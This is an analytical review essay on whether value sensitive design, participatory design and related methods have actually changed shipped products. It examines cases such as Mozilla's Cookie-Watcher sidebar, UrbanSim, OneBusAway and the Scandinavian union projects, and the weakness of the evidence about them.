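# What Value-Centered Design Has Changed in Shipped Technology

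## What are these design methods, and what would count as changing a product?

Value-centered design is an umbrella term for methods that deliberately bring human values, such as privacy, fairness and workers' control over their own jobs, into the design of technology. Trade unions and computer scientists in Scandinavia began the oldest of these methods in the early 1970s. The newest, which developers apply mostly to artificial intelligence, took shape in the late 2010s. According to Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, most of these methods involve systematic attention to morally important values, starting early, while a product can still change. They also share the assumption that a technology's social effects depend on how its makers designed it as well as on how people use it.

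### Four methods

Participatory design (PD) is design in which the people who will use a system, or live with its effects, take part in deciding what it does. It grew out of Scandinavian union projects, the first started by the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union in 1971. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) describes a project in which print workers found formal descriptions of a planned system too abstract, so the designers made mock-ups: paper boxes stood in for the mouse and the laser printer, and large drawings for the screen. Workers could then act out their job on the imaginary machine without having to put their craft into words. Designers work this way partly for practical reasons: they learn more about the work, and users resist the result less. There is also a political reason, which is that workers have a right to a say in decisions about their work. A project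 may give workers a real voice without changing the software much, or produce better software without giving workers more power.

Value sensitive design (VSD) came out of American research on how people interact with computers. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed it since the mid-1990s. Its practitioners work out which values a technology affects, whose values they are, and which technical choices support or undermine them. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) catalogues 14 techniques. One of them, "value dams and flows", has designers leave out features that some stakeholders strongly oppose and keep the ones that most people want.

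Privacy by design applies similar thinking to a single value. Ann Cavoukian began using the term in the 1990s, when she was privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. Her *Privacy by Design* defines it as embedding privacy in a technology's specifications, usually through the Fair Information Practices, a widely accepted set of principles for handling personal data. In practice, designers hold less data, encrypt it, and assess a system's impact on privacy at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. A 1995 publication by her office and the Dutch data protection authority included a flowchart for system designers. Cavoukian, an advocate of the method, holds that privacy need not reduce function or profit. Van de Poel, however, treats conflict between values as an ordinary part of design. A lighter car, for example, burns less fuel but leaves less room for airbags. EU law now requires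 a version of privacy by design.

Ethics by design has no single founder. Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) used the phrase in *Ethics by Design* to ask whether engineers can and should build "ethically-aware agents". It has since come to mean building ethical requirements into each stage of a project instead of reviewing the finished product. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) is the fullest version, written for researchers who receive EU funding. It starts from six principles, including fairness, transparency and respect for human agency, derives requirements from each (for instance, users must know that they are dealing with an AI system), and then assigns tasks to the stages of development. Applicants for EU funding do not have to follow the approach.

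### How value sensitive design works

VSD has the most developed theory of the four, and its vocabulary is useful for judging the others. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, divide the work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, what they mean by a value such as trust or privacy, and how to trade one value against another. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to learn what people care about and whether a design has worked. In a technical investigation, they study how the properties of existing systems affect values, or build new systems to suit the values they want. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link protects the privacy of the people in the room but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is there. Designers move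 back and forth among the three investigations, using the results of one to revise another.

The people in question include more than the users. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, have often focused on doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers and neglected patients. Friedman's group met the same problem in its own laboratory. The researchers replaced an office window view with a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside, to study whether it benefited the occupant. But the camera also filmed people crossing the plaza, so the researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 at length. In the preliminary results, the people on the plaza worried more about the display of their images than the people watching from the office did.

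Friedman and her co-authors hold that a product's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that the outcome also depends on the people using it. A screwdriver turns screws well and can also be used for prying or weeding, but it works badly as a ladle. A shared calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail favours accountability and makes privacy difficult, though colleagues could still agree to write "busy" in every slot. Some critics go further and hold that use, rather than design, determines which values a technology realises. Van de Poel partly agrees, but answers that design still determines which actions are open to users. On either view, a product's features alone are not enough to establish its effect.

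Defining a value is also difficult. In 2003 Friedman and her co-authors defined it as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and the 2017 definition adds a focus on ethics and morality. Van de Poel thinks even this is too loose, because some people find it important to treat other races or genders differently, and that does not make discrimination morally valuable. A team can therefore build exactly what its stakeholders asked for without serving any moral value.

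### From a requirement to an effect on people

The claim that a method "put privacy into" a product can mean different things, and each needs its own evidence. In a hypothetical example, a running app lets users publish a map of each run. A team applies VSD, which looks for indirect stakeholders, so it interviews the people who live with the runners. Several point out that the maps reveal their home address without anyone having asked them. The team proposes a privacy warning.

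At the earliest stage, the value exists only as a written requirement. Van de Poel describes a hierarchy in which designers translate a value into a norm for the situation, and the norm into a requirement that an engineer can build to. Here the value is privacy, and the norm might be that no runner should reveal a home by accident. The requirement would be that the app shows a warning before it publishes a route that starts or ends at a frequent address. A different idea of privacy could lead to a different requirement. If privacy is secrecy, the app should probably cut off both ends of every route and store as little as it can. If it is control over one's information, a warning and a choice are enough, at least for the runner. If it means that information should stay within the setting where people shared it, the app could show the map only to the running club. To show that the value reached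 this stage, an outsider needs the dated requirements document, and preferably an earlier draft without the warning. This is the easiest kind of success to achieve, because a requirement takes little work to write, but a manager can delete it the following week.

The next stage is a prototype, a working build in which the warning appears at the right moment, with notes from a few test sessions. It shows that the design can be built, and many projects stop there. Bossen, Dindler and colleagues observe in *Evaluation, sustainability and long-term effects of participatory design projects* that PD projects often aim at a proof of concept and seldom check which results last. A well-known Scandinavian system for newspaper layout reached pilot sites before the vendor ran short of capital, and Friedman's early work on cookie controls in the Mozilla browser served as a proof of concept for VSD. Bødker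 and Kyng (2018), both veterans of the field, call in *Participatory Design that Matters* for deploying working prototypes and for lasting impact.

A product has shipped when users have it outside any study. For the warning, the evidence would be the public version of the app, its release notes, and a check by somebody who did not work on it. A warning that appears only in a test version for volunteers has not shipped. One that runners must first switch on in a settings menu has technically shipped, but few will ever see it.

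Whether the warning is still there three or five years later is a separate question, which can be checked in archived versions of the app. Companies remove features during redesigns, after a change of ownership, or when a sales team notices people publishing fewer maps. Removal isn't always a setback, because the company may have replaced the warning with something that protects the housemates better, such as automatically hiding the start of every run.

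The last stage, an effect on people, is the hardest to establish. The company could show the warning to a random half of its users and count how many published routes in each half reveal a home. Counting taps on "I understand" would not show whether the warning had changed what people publish. Friedman and her co-authors give the example of a browser that asks about every single cookie, which supports informed consent in principle but is such a nuisance that it is largely unusable. A runner who dismisses the same message every morning is in a similar position. The housemates who made the original complaint do not appear in the usage data, so someone would have to ask them. Under Van de Poel's strict standard, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, a system embodies a value only if the designers intended that value and proper use of the system realises it. A warning that everyone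 ignores would therefore not embody privacy, even if the team sincerely intended it to. He also concedes, in the 2024 chapter, that no good methods yet exist for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended.

Launch decisions, which are choices to release, delay, change, restrict or withdraw a product, do not fit on this scale. Suppose the company had planned to open all its running maps to the public in June but, after hearing from the housemates, opened them only to a runner's friends. That could protect more people than any warning, but it would add no new feature and leave no trace in the app. The evidence would be in the company's records: a launch plan that predates the interviews, a note of who changed it and why, and some sign that the firm lost money or time as a result. Without such records, an outsider cannot tell whether the company held back the maps to protect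 privacy or because its servers were not ready.

### Why it is hard to credit the method

At any of these stages, the warning might have appeared without the method. A regulator may have been asking questions, a rival app may have had a scandal, or an engineer who had once been stalked may have raised the matter before anyone held a workshop. Attributing the change to the method means showing that it would not have happened otherwise.

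The experiment on a random half of users measures how the warning affects runners, not whether VSD led to the warning. Testing that would require comparing design teams that used VSD with similar teams that did not, and teams are scarce and expensive. If 30 in 100 ordinary teams would have added such a warning unprompted, and VSD raised the figure to 60, a trial would need a little over 40 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few companies have 80 teams working on comparable products, and fewer would let a researcher randomly assign their design methods.

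A weaker comparison is possible if the company introduced VSD in its fitness division but not in its travel division. A researcher could count privacy protections in both divisions before and after, and credit VSD with any additional increase in the fitness division. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if protections would otherwise have increased by the same amount in both divisions. It would fail if a newspaper story about stalked runners led the fitness division to add protections in the same year.

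Few such comparisons have been published. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools meant to make AI development more ethical, including checklists, workshop guides and software. They distinguish a tool's effectiveness, whether using it causes the outcome its makers want in a given setting, from its usability, how easily people can use it. A privacy checklist, for example, can be easy to fill in without changing the app. Most evaluations tested usability, typically with a handful of people in a laboratory. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly.

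The evidence on the older methods is little better. In *Evaluation in participatory design*, Bossen, Dindler and Iversen searched papers from the field's main conference from 1990 to 2014 and special journal issues, and found 17 that evaluated the field's central aims, such as empowerment and democracy. Researchers, rather than participants, ran these evaluations and generally gave little detail about their methods.

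Another weakness is that the people who judge a project are often the people who ran it. Of the 27 AI tools in the sample, 15 came from industry, and in four publications all the test participants worked at the same large technology firm as the evaluators. (Berman and his co-authors also work in industry research, and they disclose that some of them have built such tools.) This can distort the result even when everyone is honest. A researcher who spent a month on workshops about the running app will credit them for the warning, and may never learn that the legal department had also asked for it.

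Unpublished projects also distort the record. If 50 teams try a method, five ship something, and only those five publish, the literature will show a perfect record. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that collections of design cases typically contain only successes, and ask for a collection that includes failures. They also suggest testing value sensitive design (VSD) on projects that had already failed under standard design. That would be informative, but a second attempt usually goes better than a first because the team has learned from its mistakes, so an improvement alone would not vindicate VSD. They also note that a failed project might reflect on the method or only on an unskilled designer, so no failure will count against the method unless someone decides in advance which ones should.

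With no control group, the best available evidence is circumstantial. The case for VSD in the running app would be fairly good if the requirement first appeared in the week after the interviews, if no law or rival had pushed the firm towards it, if the firm gave up some published maps to meet it, and if a manager with no stake in the method remembered the interviews as the reason. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies do not publish their requirements documents or launch plans. A method may therefore have changed a product without leaving any public evidence, so when there is no evidence, we cannot tell whether it did.

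## How many value sensitive design projects reached users?

No published review seems to have counted how many value sensitive design (VSD) projects led to a shipped product. Reviewers have instead counted how many teams analysed the values at stake, asked people about them, and worked on a technology in response. Finding out what reached users requires checking each project, and there is little evidence to check. VSD's best-known browser software was probably never used outside the laboratory. Two larger systems associated with VSD, a city simulation called UrbanSim and a bus information service called OneBusAway, did reach users, but both were already in use when the VSD work on them was unfinished or had not begun.

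### What the reviewers counted

In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) found 17 papers, about 8 per cent of the 219 they were able to read, in which a team developed a technology using VSD's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations together. They searched four scholarly libraries for work published between 1996 and 2016 and added every paper listed on the website of Friedman's laboratory. Of the other papers, 106 applied none of the three investigations, 63 only worked out what particular values mean, 22 developed individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to the method.

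The 17 projects range from a travel aid for deaf-blind people to software for parents who monitor their teenagers' phones. Every team proposed technical measures to support the values it had identified. But Winkler and Spiekermann did not record whether anybody used the results outside a study, so a feature in a laboratory prototype counts the same as one in a widely used product.

Their findings about how the teams worked are also discouraging. Only four of the 17 reported moving back and forth between the investigations, which is supposed to be central to the method, and the reviewers call this "alarming". Seven teams consulted people after doing their technical work, and none of them reported any iteration, so there is no sign that people's objections changed the design.

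Friedman or her close collaborator Alan Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers on complete applications, and a method that works for its inventors may not work for a product team with a deadline. But the search could only find work that academics had published and labelled as VSD. It would have missed a company that used the method without publishing about it, or a shipped system whose developers wrote about something else. The main 2010 paper on OneBusAway is not among the 17.

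Gerdes and Frandsen's 2023 review, subtitled "what happened to the technical investigations?", examines how researchers carry out the technical part of VSD, using literature from 1996 to 2023. This bears more directly on whether projects shipped, but the review does not count released products. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, cite it for the finding that VSD researchers frequently neglect technical work.

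Cociancig and Heuer found 474 studies from 2000 to 2024 whose abstracts mention VSD, and kept the 37 that applied the method, unmodified, to an AI system. All three investigations appear in 21 of the 37. This figure is not comparable to the 17 out of 219, because Cociancig and Heuer had already excluded 155 publications for applying no investigation at all. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating a phase of the work. Some teams collected feedback on a prototype and left the redesign for later.

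Most of the technical investigations in these AI studies consisted of translating values into design requirements, usually without a stated procedure. In the running-app example from the previous section, the privacy warning exists only in a document at this stage. Cociancig and Heuer also found just one study that mentions generative AI, so readers can learn very little from this literature about the AI products that most people now use.

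### The cookie sidebar in Mozilla

The project that introduced many researchers to VSD concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the visitor later. Some, called third-party cookies, come from a company other than the one running the site, often an advertiser, which can use them to follow the same person from site to site. Around 2000, according to a US government report that Friedman and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of websites that collected personal information neither told visitors about it nor asked for their consent.

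In 2002, Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten published work that asked what informed consent would require of a browser. They settled on five criteria, drawn partly from the rules that protect people in medical and psychological research. The browser should disclose a cookie's likely benefits and harms (disclosure), and the user should understand them (comprehension). Nobody should force or manipulate the choice (voluntariness), the user should be capable of making it (competence), and the user should have a clear opportunity to accept or refuse, and to withdraw later (agreement).

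The team then used the criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to refuse them. But neither browser showed users what harm a particular cookie might do, and Internet Explorer made them decline third-party cookies one at a time. By default, both browsers still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as they had in 1995. This part of the project needed no new software and produced a list of specific defects that any browser maker could have fixed.

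The researchers next modified Mozilla, the open-source code behind Netscape Navigator, by adding a sidebar called Cookie-Watcher. It displayed a coloured entry whenever a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking on an entry opened information about that cookie and the controls for managing it. Five people evaluated an early version, and the team later tested the software with eight. Observing users in the early trials led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of the value, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them.

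A test with eight people can reveal that a button is confusing, but it is too small to show that a sidebar leads to better decisions about cookies, because each person accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the result. It also cannot show whether people would still glance at the sidebar after a month.

In 2002 the team said it wanted its work included in the official browser. There is no good evidence that this happened. A year later, Friedman and colleagues listed the project as completed and described it as an early "proof-of-concept". They did not mention a release, though they would have had good reason to if there had been one.

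Mozilla's later browser, Firefox, eventually restricted cookies, but the documented reasons suggest that the change did not come from value sensitive design work. *Next Steps for the Firefox Cookie Policy* (2013), written by a developer who worked on the change, describes a plan to match the best practice among competing browsers and then improve on it. The new policy entered a test version in February 2013. By May the developers had confirmed only two cases in which it unintentionally broke something, but Mozilla's chief technology officer asked for a delay of one release cycle to measure the policy's performance. Mozilla dates its first blocking of trackers to 2015.

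The later protections also rest on a different idea of what users need. Cookie-Watcher informed people and left the decision to them, as websites' later consent banners are meant to do. Firefox's Enhanced Tracking Protection blocked third-party cookies from companies on a list, and its Total Cookie Protection restricts every company's cookies. Neither depends on the user noticing a red entry in a sidebar. Some people at Mozilla may have learned from the VSD papers, but competition between browsers would be enough to explain the 2013 change.

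### UrbanSim

UrbanSim is a simulation that forecasts how a city will grow over twenty years or more under different policies, such as a new rail line or a limit on building at the city's edge. Its developers meant it for planners and for citizens who disagree about what to build. By June 2003, when Friedman and colleagues described it, UrbanSim had already been used in the regions around Honolulu, Salt Lake City, Houston, and Eugene and Springfield in Oregon. The five-year redevelopment under Borning and Friedman, in which value sensitive design had a central part, was still in progress, so it cannot explain why those four regions took up the software.

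It is also unclear how much difference using the simulation made. In Eugene and Springfield, the developers loaded data from 1980, ran the simulation forward to 1994, and compared the predicted number of jobs in each small area with the actual number. The correlation was 0.917 over a radius of one grid cell, which is a good result for a forecast. But the test did not measure whether a planning meeting became fairer or whether a council built a different road.

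The redevelopment team distinguished the values it wanted to build into the simulation from those residents might hold. It chose to build in fairness, accountability and support for democracy. Residents might care about open space, cheap housing, short commutes, property rights or minimal government, and the team did not want the simulation to favour any of these over another. The designers therefore gave people a web interface with many indicators, such as the acres of farmland lost each year or the share of trips made on foot, grouped under economic, environmental and social headings. A resident worried about sprawl and a developer worried about land supply could each look up the consequences that mattered to them.

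To model walking usefully, a simulation has to divide the city into much smaller pieces than it needs for car traffic. A simulation that cannot represent walking puts people who want walkable neighbourhoods at a disadvantage before the debate begins. Friedman and colleagues give this as an example of a value driving an engineering choice. However, the Eugene maps in the same paper already use cells 150 metres across, and Eugene was one of the regions using UrbanSim before the redevelopment was finished. The fine grid may have come first, and the fairness argument may have been an additional reason to keep it.

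The indicator interface is the more plausible contribution. Schwartzman and Borning's 2007 version is one of Winkler and Spiekermann's 17 projects. But any planning agency would have wanted some indicators, since a simulation without summary figures is of little use to it. A comparison of the indicators available before and after the redevelopment could support crediting VSD if it found some that only the less powerful participants had asked for. Minutes of a public meeting where someone used one of these to change a plan would be stronger evidence.

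### OneBusAway

OneBusAway tells bus riders when the next bus will actually arrive. Ferris, Watkins and Borning (2010) write in *OneBusAway* that the project began because Ferris rode the bus a lot and was fed up with the existing tools. The Seattle area's transit agency had been tracking its buses since the late 1990s and offered the information on the web and by text message, but riders at a stop could not look up their bus by entering the number posted on the sign. Ferris made that possible and added versions for ordinary telephones, text messages and the iPhone. The service launched in summer 2008 after informal trials with students and frequent riders. In August 2009 its website had nearly 16,000 unique visitors, and more than 2,300 people phoned in.

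That same month, 488 users answered a survey. Some 92 per cent said OneBusAway had made them more satisfied with public transport, and 91 per cent said they spent less time waiting. About a fifth felt safer, with larger gains among women, and the rest reported no change. Many said they could stay indoors, or away from a stop that worried them, until the bus was due. In a follow-up survey, 139 of these users estimated that they walked about seven more blocks a week on average, often to catch a faster bus on a different route.

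These effects are valuable if they are real. The respondents came mostly through the project's own website, its Twitter account and Seattle blogs, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Seventy per cent were men, compared with 46 per cent of the riders in an earlier survey by the transit agency. Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that respondents reported their own behaviour and that there was no control group. They planned a stronger study that would track the movements of people who had never heard of OneBusAway and give half of them access midway through.

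But even a perfect result from that study would show the value of bus information, not of VSD, because the team began applying VSD systematically only in autumn 2009, after the survey had closed. Every benefit in the survey came from a product that an annoyed passenger had built and improved in the usual way, using bug reports and code from volunteers. One user who wanted to see arrivals at several nearby stops on a single screen wrote that feature, and it became available to everyone.

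The developers had more ideas than time, so they turned to value sensitive design to decide what to build next. They wanted to meet the needs of the wider public while giving special weight to people who depend on buses for basic mobility, which they described as a matter of fairness and justice. One of the first projects they considered was an interface for blind and deaf-blind riders.

Value sensitive design probably made a difference in the work on blind and deaf-blind riders. When the 488 survey respondents suggested improvements, they repeatedly asked for apps for particular phones, searches based on their location and better trip planning, as one would expect from people who already use a service comfortably. A team that built whatever its users requested most would have had little reason to prioritize blind riders. Azenkot and colleagues published the work in 2011. It involved design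 workshops with blind and deaf-blind riders, and it is one of only four projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review that reported iterating.

A later tool, StopInfo, reached the public as part of OneBusAway. *Where's My Bus Stop?* (Campbell, Bennett and colleagues, 2014) describes how it provides detailed information from the transit agency and other riders to help blind people find a bus stop and check that it is the right one. Six blind or low-vision riders used it for five weeks, and the researchers reported that participants took trips they might not otherwise have attempted. The sample was tiny and there was no comparison group. Still, the tool served people whom the original product had served badly, and the developers had explained several years earlier why they gave such riders priority.

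Richard Ladner co-wrote both the 2011 work and another of the 17 VSD projects, on exercise technology for blind people, so the developers had a colleague with a strong interest in accessibility whatever method they used. He might have proposed a tool like StopInfo without any ranking of values. Still, StopInfo is more plausibly a shipped result of VSD than UrbanSim or the Mozilla sidebar.

Watkins, Borning and colleagues also surveyed bus drivers, in a study they published in 2013. Drivers are indirect stakeholders in OneBusAway, because passengers who see that a bus is running six minutes late also learn something about the person driving it. Researchers doing an ordinary usability study would have had no obvious reason to consult them, so the survey is good evidence that VSD can change whom designers listen to. Showing that VSD also changed the product would require a feature that the team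 added, altered or dropped because of what the drivers said.

### A company's groupware and a recruiter for Wikipedia

The two remaining cases are closer to the work of a team inside an organisation. Miller, Friedman and colleagues (2007) designed a groupware system, software that lets employees share knowledge, for a corporation and followed its use there. This is another of the four projects with reported iteration. Winkler and Spiekermann also single it out for identifying stakeholders by the role in which they would interact with the system.

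The project contributed value dams and flows, the technique of dropping features that some people strongly oppose. The reviewers call this the only structured and reproducible way of handling conflicts between values in any of the 17 projects. It also makes design changes easier to attribute. If employees object to a feature that would expose their mistakes to a manager, and the feature is then dropped, an outsider can match the objection to the omission. That is much better evidence than a designer's recollection that values informed the process.

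We cannot tell from this how much the omission mattered. The team might have dropped an unpopular feature after ordinary user testing, and employees may use a company's software because they like it or because their manager expects them to. The system's designers were also the ones who reported on it. A stronger test would have given a second group of employees a version designed in the company's usual way, then compared what people in each group shared and what they kept to themselves.

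Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed software that recommended editors whom WikiProjects, the volunteer groups that look after Wikipedia's articles on particular subjects, might invite to join. They called their approach value-sensitive algorithm design because it involves the people concerned in decisions about the algorithm itself, and they tested the software on Wikipedia itself. Cociancig and Heuer cite the approach as a rare case of fitting value sensitive design to a particular kind of AI. Most of the AI studies in their review follow much the same procedure whether the subject is a drone or a chatbot.

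Comparing editors who received an invitation with similar editors who did not would show whether invitations work, but not whether consulting the volunteers improved the recommendations. To test that, the same groups would also need suggestions from a second program, trained on past editing records without anyone's advice, and would have to judge both lists without knowing which program produced which. Wikipedia would be a good place to try this because editing histories are public and a poor recommendation does little harm.

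Doing this more widely is also hard in practice. In a study of software for education, Chen and Zhu (2019) concede that it is "challenging" to connect a wide range of human values to the many choices open to an algorithm's designer. Most of the people affected can say what they value, but they do not know, for instance, that changing how a program handles its training data will affect fairness. An engineer has to work out how to act on their values.

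### Can VSD settle a conflict?

A more basic criticism of VSD than the shortage of shipped products is that it can reveal a conflict between two values but provides no way to decide which should take priority. Manders-Huits made an influential version of this argument in 2011. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* summarises the standard objections: VSD can take what stakeholders value as its guide without asking whether they ought to value it; it offers no moral justification for trading one value against another; and it can hide the designers' own opinions behind those of the people they interviewed, which gives the result unearned authority.

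van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, extend the argument to the decision to switch a system on. They consider governments that combine data held by different agencies. Linking traffic and pollution records, for example, could help a city run a low-emission zone, but it could also subject some groups to more surveillance than others. VSD would help officials to discover these concerns. The officials would still have to decide whether to go ahead, which safeguards to require, and whether a computer or a person should handle individual cases. The authors find no criteria in VSD for making those decisions. Once the system is running, they add, its technical rules make the choice hard to reverse, and so many organisations have had a hand in it that nobody is clearly responsible.

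Their conclusion is about what the method contains, and it rests on a reading of the literature, with a final analysis of 14 papers. They did not follow any system into use. The conclusion does not show that officials who use VSD make worse decisions than officials who don't, most of whom also have no agreed rule for ranking privacy against clean air.

VSD's defenders largely accept the description but deny that it describes a fault. Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) call VSD a "formative framework", meant to shape how designers think without prescribing their conclusions. Van de Wal and colleagues themselves say they found a limit to the method's scope, not a defect. Friedman and Hendry (2019) point out that moral philosophy is "rife with disagreement", so a method tied to one theory would lose everyone who rejects that theory. A team can add a moral theory if it wishes. Van Wynsberghe's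 work on healthcare robots, for instance, is based on care ethics, which starts from the relationship between people who give and receive care.

Friedman's group also disputes that a conflict between values usually requires giving one up. In 2003 Friedman and colleagues advised designers to treat conflicts as constraints and look for a design that satisfies both sides before concluding that this is impossible. Suppose a standards committee says that only one technical protocol will work, and that protocol is bad for privacy. A VSD team that produces a workable alternative gives the committee's opponents a much better argument, though it doesn't settle any philosophical question.

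That is a fair reply where such a design exists, but the advice is weaker where none does. Friedman and Hendry suggest either concentrating on actions that everyone can support or pausing until people reach a consensus. A research group can wait, but a company with a release date that chooses to wait is making a launch decision, one that favours whoever is happy with things as they are.

Value dams and flows goes further, because it tells designers what to remove. But it has designers weigh objections by their strength, not their merit. If a government planned software to detect benefit fraud, people committing fraud and honest claimants who feared a false accusation would both strongly oppose it. The technique gives designers no reason to treat those two objections differently, although nearly everyone would.

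Adding an ethical theory to VSD, as some critics recommend, has not yet made much practical difference. Only two of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer examined derived their values from an explicit theory. They found that the practical effect was to replace VSD's list of values with a different, ranked list. A ranking helps designers make trade-offs, but they still have to justify choosing that theory over its rivals.

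The two deployed systems suggest that teams get around the problem by choosing the values themselves. The UrbanSim developers decided that the software should support fairness, accountability and democracy. The OneBusAway developers decided that people who depend on buses deserved special weight. Both decisions seem reasonable and gave the later work a direction, but VSD did not require them. A bus company that cared mainly about revenue could have conducted the same interviews, identified the same stakeholders, and built its next feature for commuters with expensive phones.

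## What did the Scandinavian participatory design projects leave behind?

The researchers who began participatory design (PD) in Scandinavia had already sided with the workers, so they did not have to work out whose values a system should serve. Their projects, which ran from 1971 into the late 1980s, left behind union training courses, agreements between unions and employers, and design methods that people still use. Some of the software outlasted its project, but the most ambitious system never became a commercial product. In most of the workplaces, staff stopped taking part in design when the researchers left.

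### Teaching unions about computers

In *Users and computers*, Kyng (1996), who worked on two of the later projects, writes that Scandinavian unions around 1970 bargained over wages and hours and left technology to management, on the assumption that each technical problem had one best solution. Many people on the shop floor were less content with this. At its 1970 annual meeting, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to study new technology from the workers' side, and the project ran from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973.

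At one factory, the project looked at a new computer system for planning production. Bødker and Kyng recount that the system made extra overtime inevitable and that its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look anything up. Workers also could not program the factory's new computer-controlled machine tools on the shop floor. A union that learns this before the equipment arrives can ask for something different, instead of only being able to complain about the overtime a year later.

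The project produced textbooks, training programmes and the first technology agreements, which are contracts between a union and an employer on how the employer may introduce and use new technology. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) dates the earliest agreement to 1973, at the company Viking Askim. This agreement is easier to credit to the project than most of the results researchers claim for these projects, because it came in the project's final year and covered the same subject, and unions had not previously bargained over technology. Unions would probably have taken up computers eventually, so the project may have brought the change forward by some years.

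Researchers in Sweden and Denmark followed with DEMOS (1975–79) and DUE (1977–80). *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) describes their worry that, in ordinary consultation, workers who join a project group appointed by management are likely to end up as "hostages" with no real influence. The researchers therefore advised a local union to set up its own study group alongside management's, often with an outside adviser. The study group would investigate the planned system, write down what its members already knew about their jobs, and take its demands into negotiations. National unions would supply courses and expert help.

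The Danish courses lasted a week. Kyng puts attendance at 300 to 500 people a year over 13 years, or 3,900 to 6,500 in all. The main Danish union federation had 1.4 million members, so fewer than one in 200 can have attended. But the courses were meant for shop stewards and other interested workers, and one steward who understands a new system can bargain for a whole department, though nobody seems to have checked how many stewards went on to do so.

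### Which projects could have influenced the law?

Section 12 of Norway's Worker Protection and Working Environment Act closely resembles the projects' demands. It requires employers to keep workers and their representatives informed about the systems used to plan and carry out work, and about planned changes to them. Workers must also receive enough training to use the systems, and must take part in designing them.

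The Act dates from 4 February 1977, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig. The metalworkers' project had ended more than three years earlier, so it could have influenced the drafting. DEMOS is not a plausible source because it was only half finished at the time and took place in Sweden. Neither is DUE, which began in Denmark in 1977, nor are the best-known projects, UTOPIA and Florence, which date from the 1980s.

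Even the metalworkers' project has a strong competitor as an explanation for the Act. Bjerknes and Bratteteig credit an earlier programme, which the Norwegian union and employers' federations had run together since the 1960s. The employers wanted efficiency, the unions wanted more power for workers, and both thought more engaged workers would help. A law with that history might well have passed without the metalworkers' project. The project's most likely contribution is the part of section 12 that covers planning systems. A drafting committee's paper citing the union's reports would support that, but the published histories do not mention one.

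Gunilla Bradley, who studied the effects of computers on office staff at a Swedish insurance company, made a bolder claim. She told Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992) that projects like hers had made people more aware of the effects of computers at work and so led to changes in legislation, such as the Work Environment Act. Their paper, *Participatory Design Projects*, then lists national legislation among the achievements of participatory design. But it dates Bradley's study to the late 1970s, and Norway and Sweden both passed their work environment acts in 1977, so her results could have influenced the original legislation only if they reached legislators almost at once. They may have influenced later amendments or how officials applied the law.

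### What lasted after the researchers left

Clement and his colleagues wanted to know what happened to participatory design projects after the conference papers about them were published. They found 25 papers from the 1980s in the proceedings of an international working group on computers and work, and wrote to an author of each. Fifteen replied. The study used the ten most substantive replies, which covered projects in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy and Canada.

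Most of the Scandinavian projects that set out to build a system left behind one that people kept using. But once the researchers had gone, employers and technical staff went back to designing without the users. Siv Friis, who ran two Swedish projects, reported that the traditional organisation of work "was regained the minute most of the research projects stopped".

The finding about software depends on only four projects, because the retrospective doesn't describe what happened to the software from the others. One of the four is UTOPIA, whose system failed commercially. All the information came from researchers describing their own work, and Clement had led one of the ten projects himself. No one had done an in-depth follow-up of any of the ten. The finding about participation is more believable because the researchers were admitting a disappointment.

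One of the longer-lived systems came from Germany, where Peter Mambrey and his colleagues had helped a small school and a local authority develop their own information systems. Mambrey was surprised that the software was still running years later, with no one from the project maintaining it. He also thought it was conservative, because the users had copied their existing ways of working into it. Staff may keep a program because it does not change their jobs, so long use does not show that participation improved anyone's work.

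Kari Thoresen of the Norwegian Computing Centre helped local work groups design systems for their own circumstances. One of these, a case-handling system, sold unexpectedly well to town planning departments. Another, a personnel system she developed with a single hospital department, was still in demand from other departments a decade later. These later users had no part in the design, so they can't have liked the software merely because they helped make it. But it isn't clear what else they could have bought. If planning departments had no competing product to choose, almost any competent one would have sold.

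In the Florence project, Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig worked with nurses in a Norwegian hospital between 1984 and 1987 on software for the information nurses need each day about their patients. They built two prototypes and then a pilot system, which one ward kept using after the project formally ended. The following year, the computer broke down. The nurses wanted the system back, and the researchers pressed the vendor to repair the machine as its contract required, but the vendor never did. Clement and his colleagues attributed this partly to the nurses' weak position in the hospital and the project's isolation from senior management.

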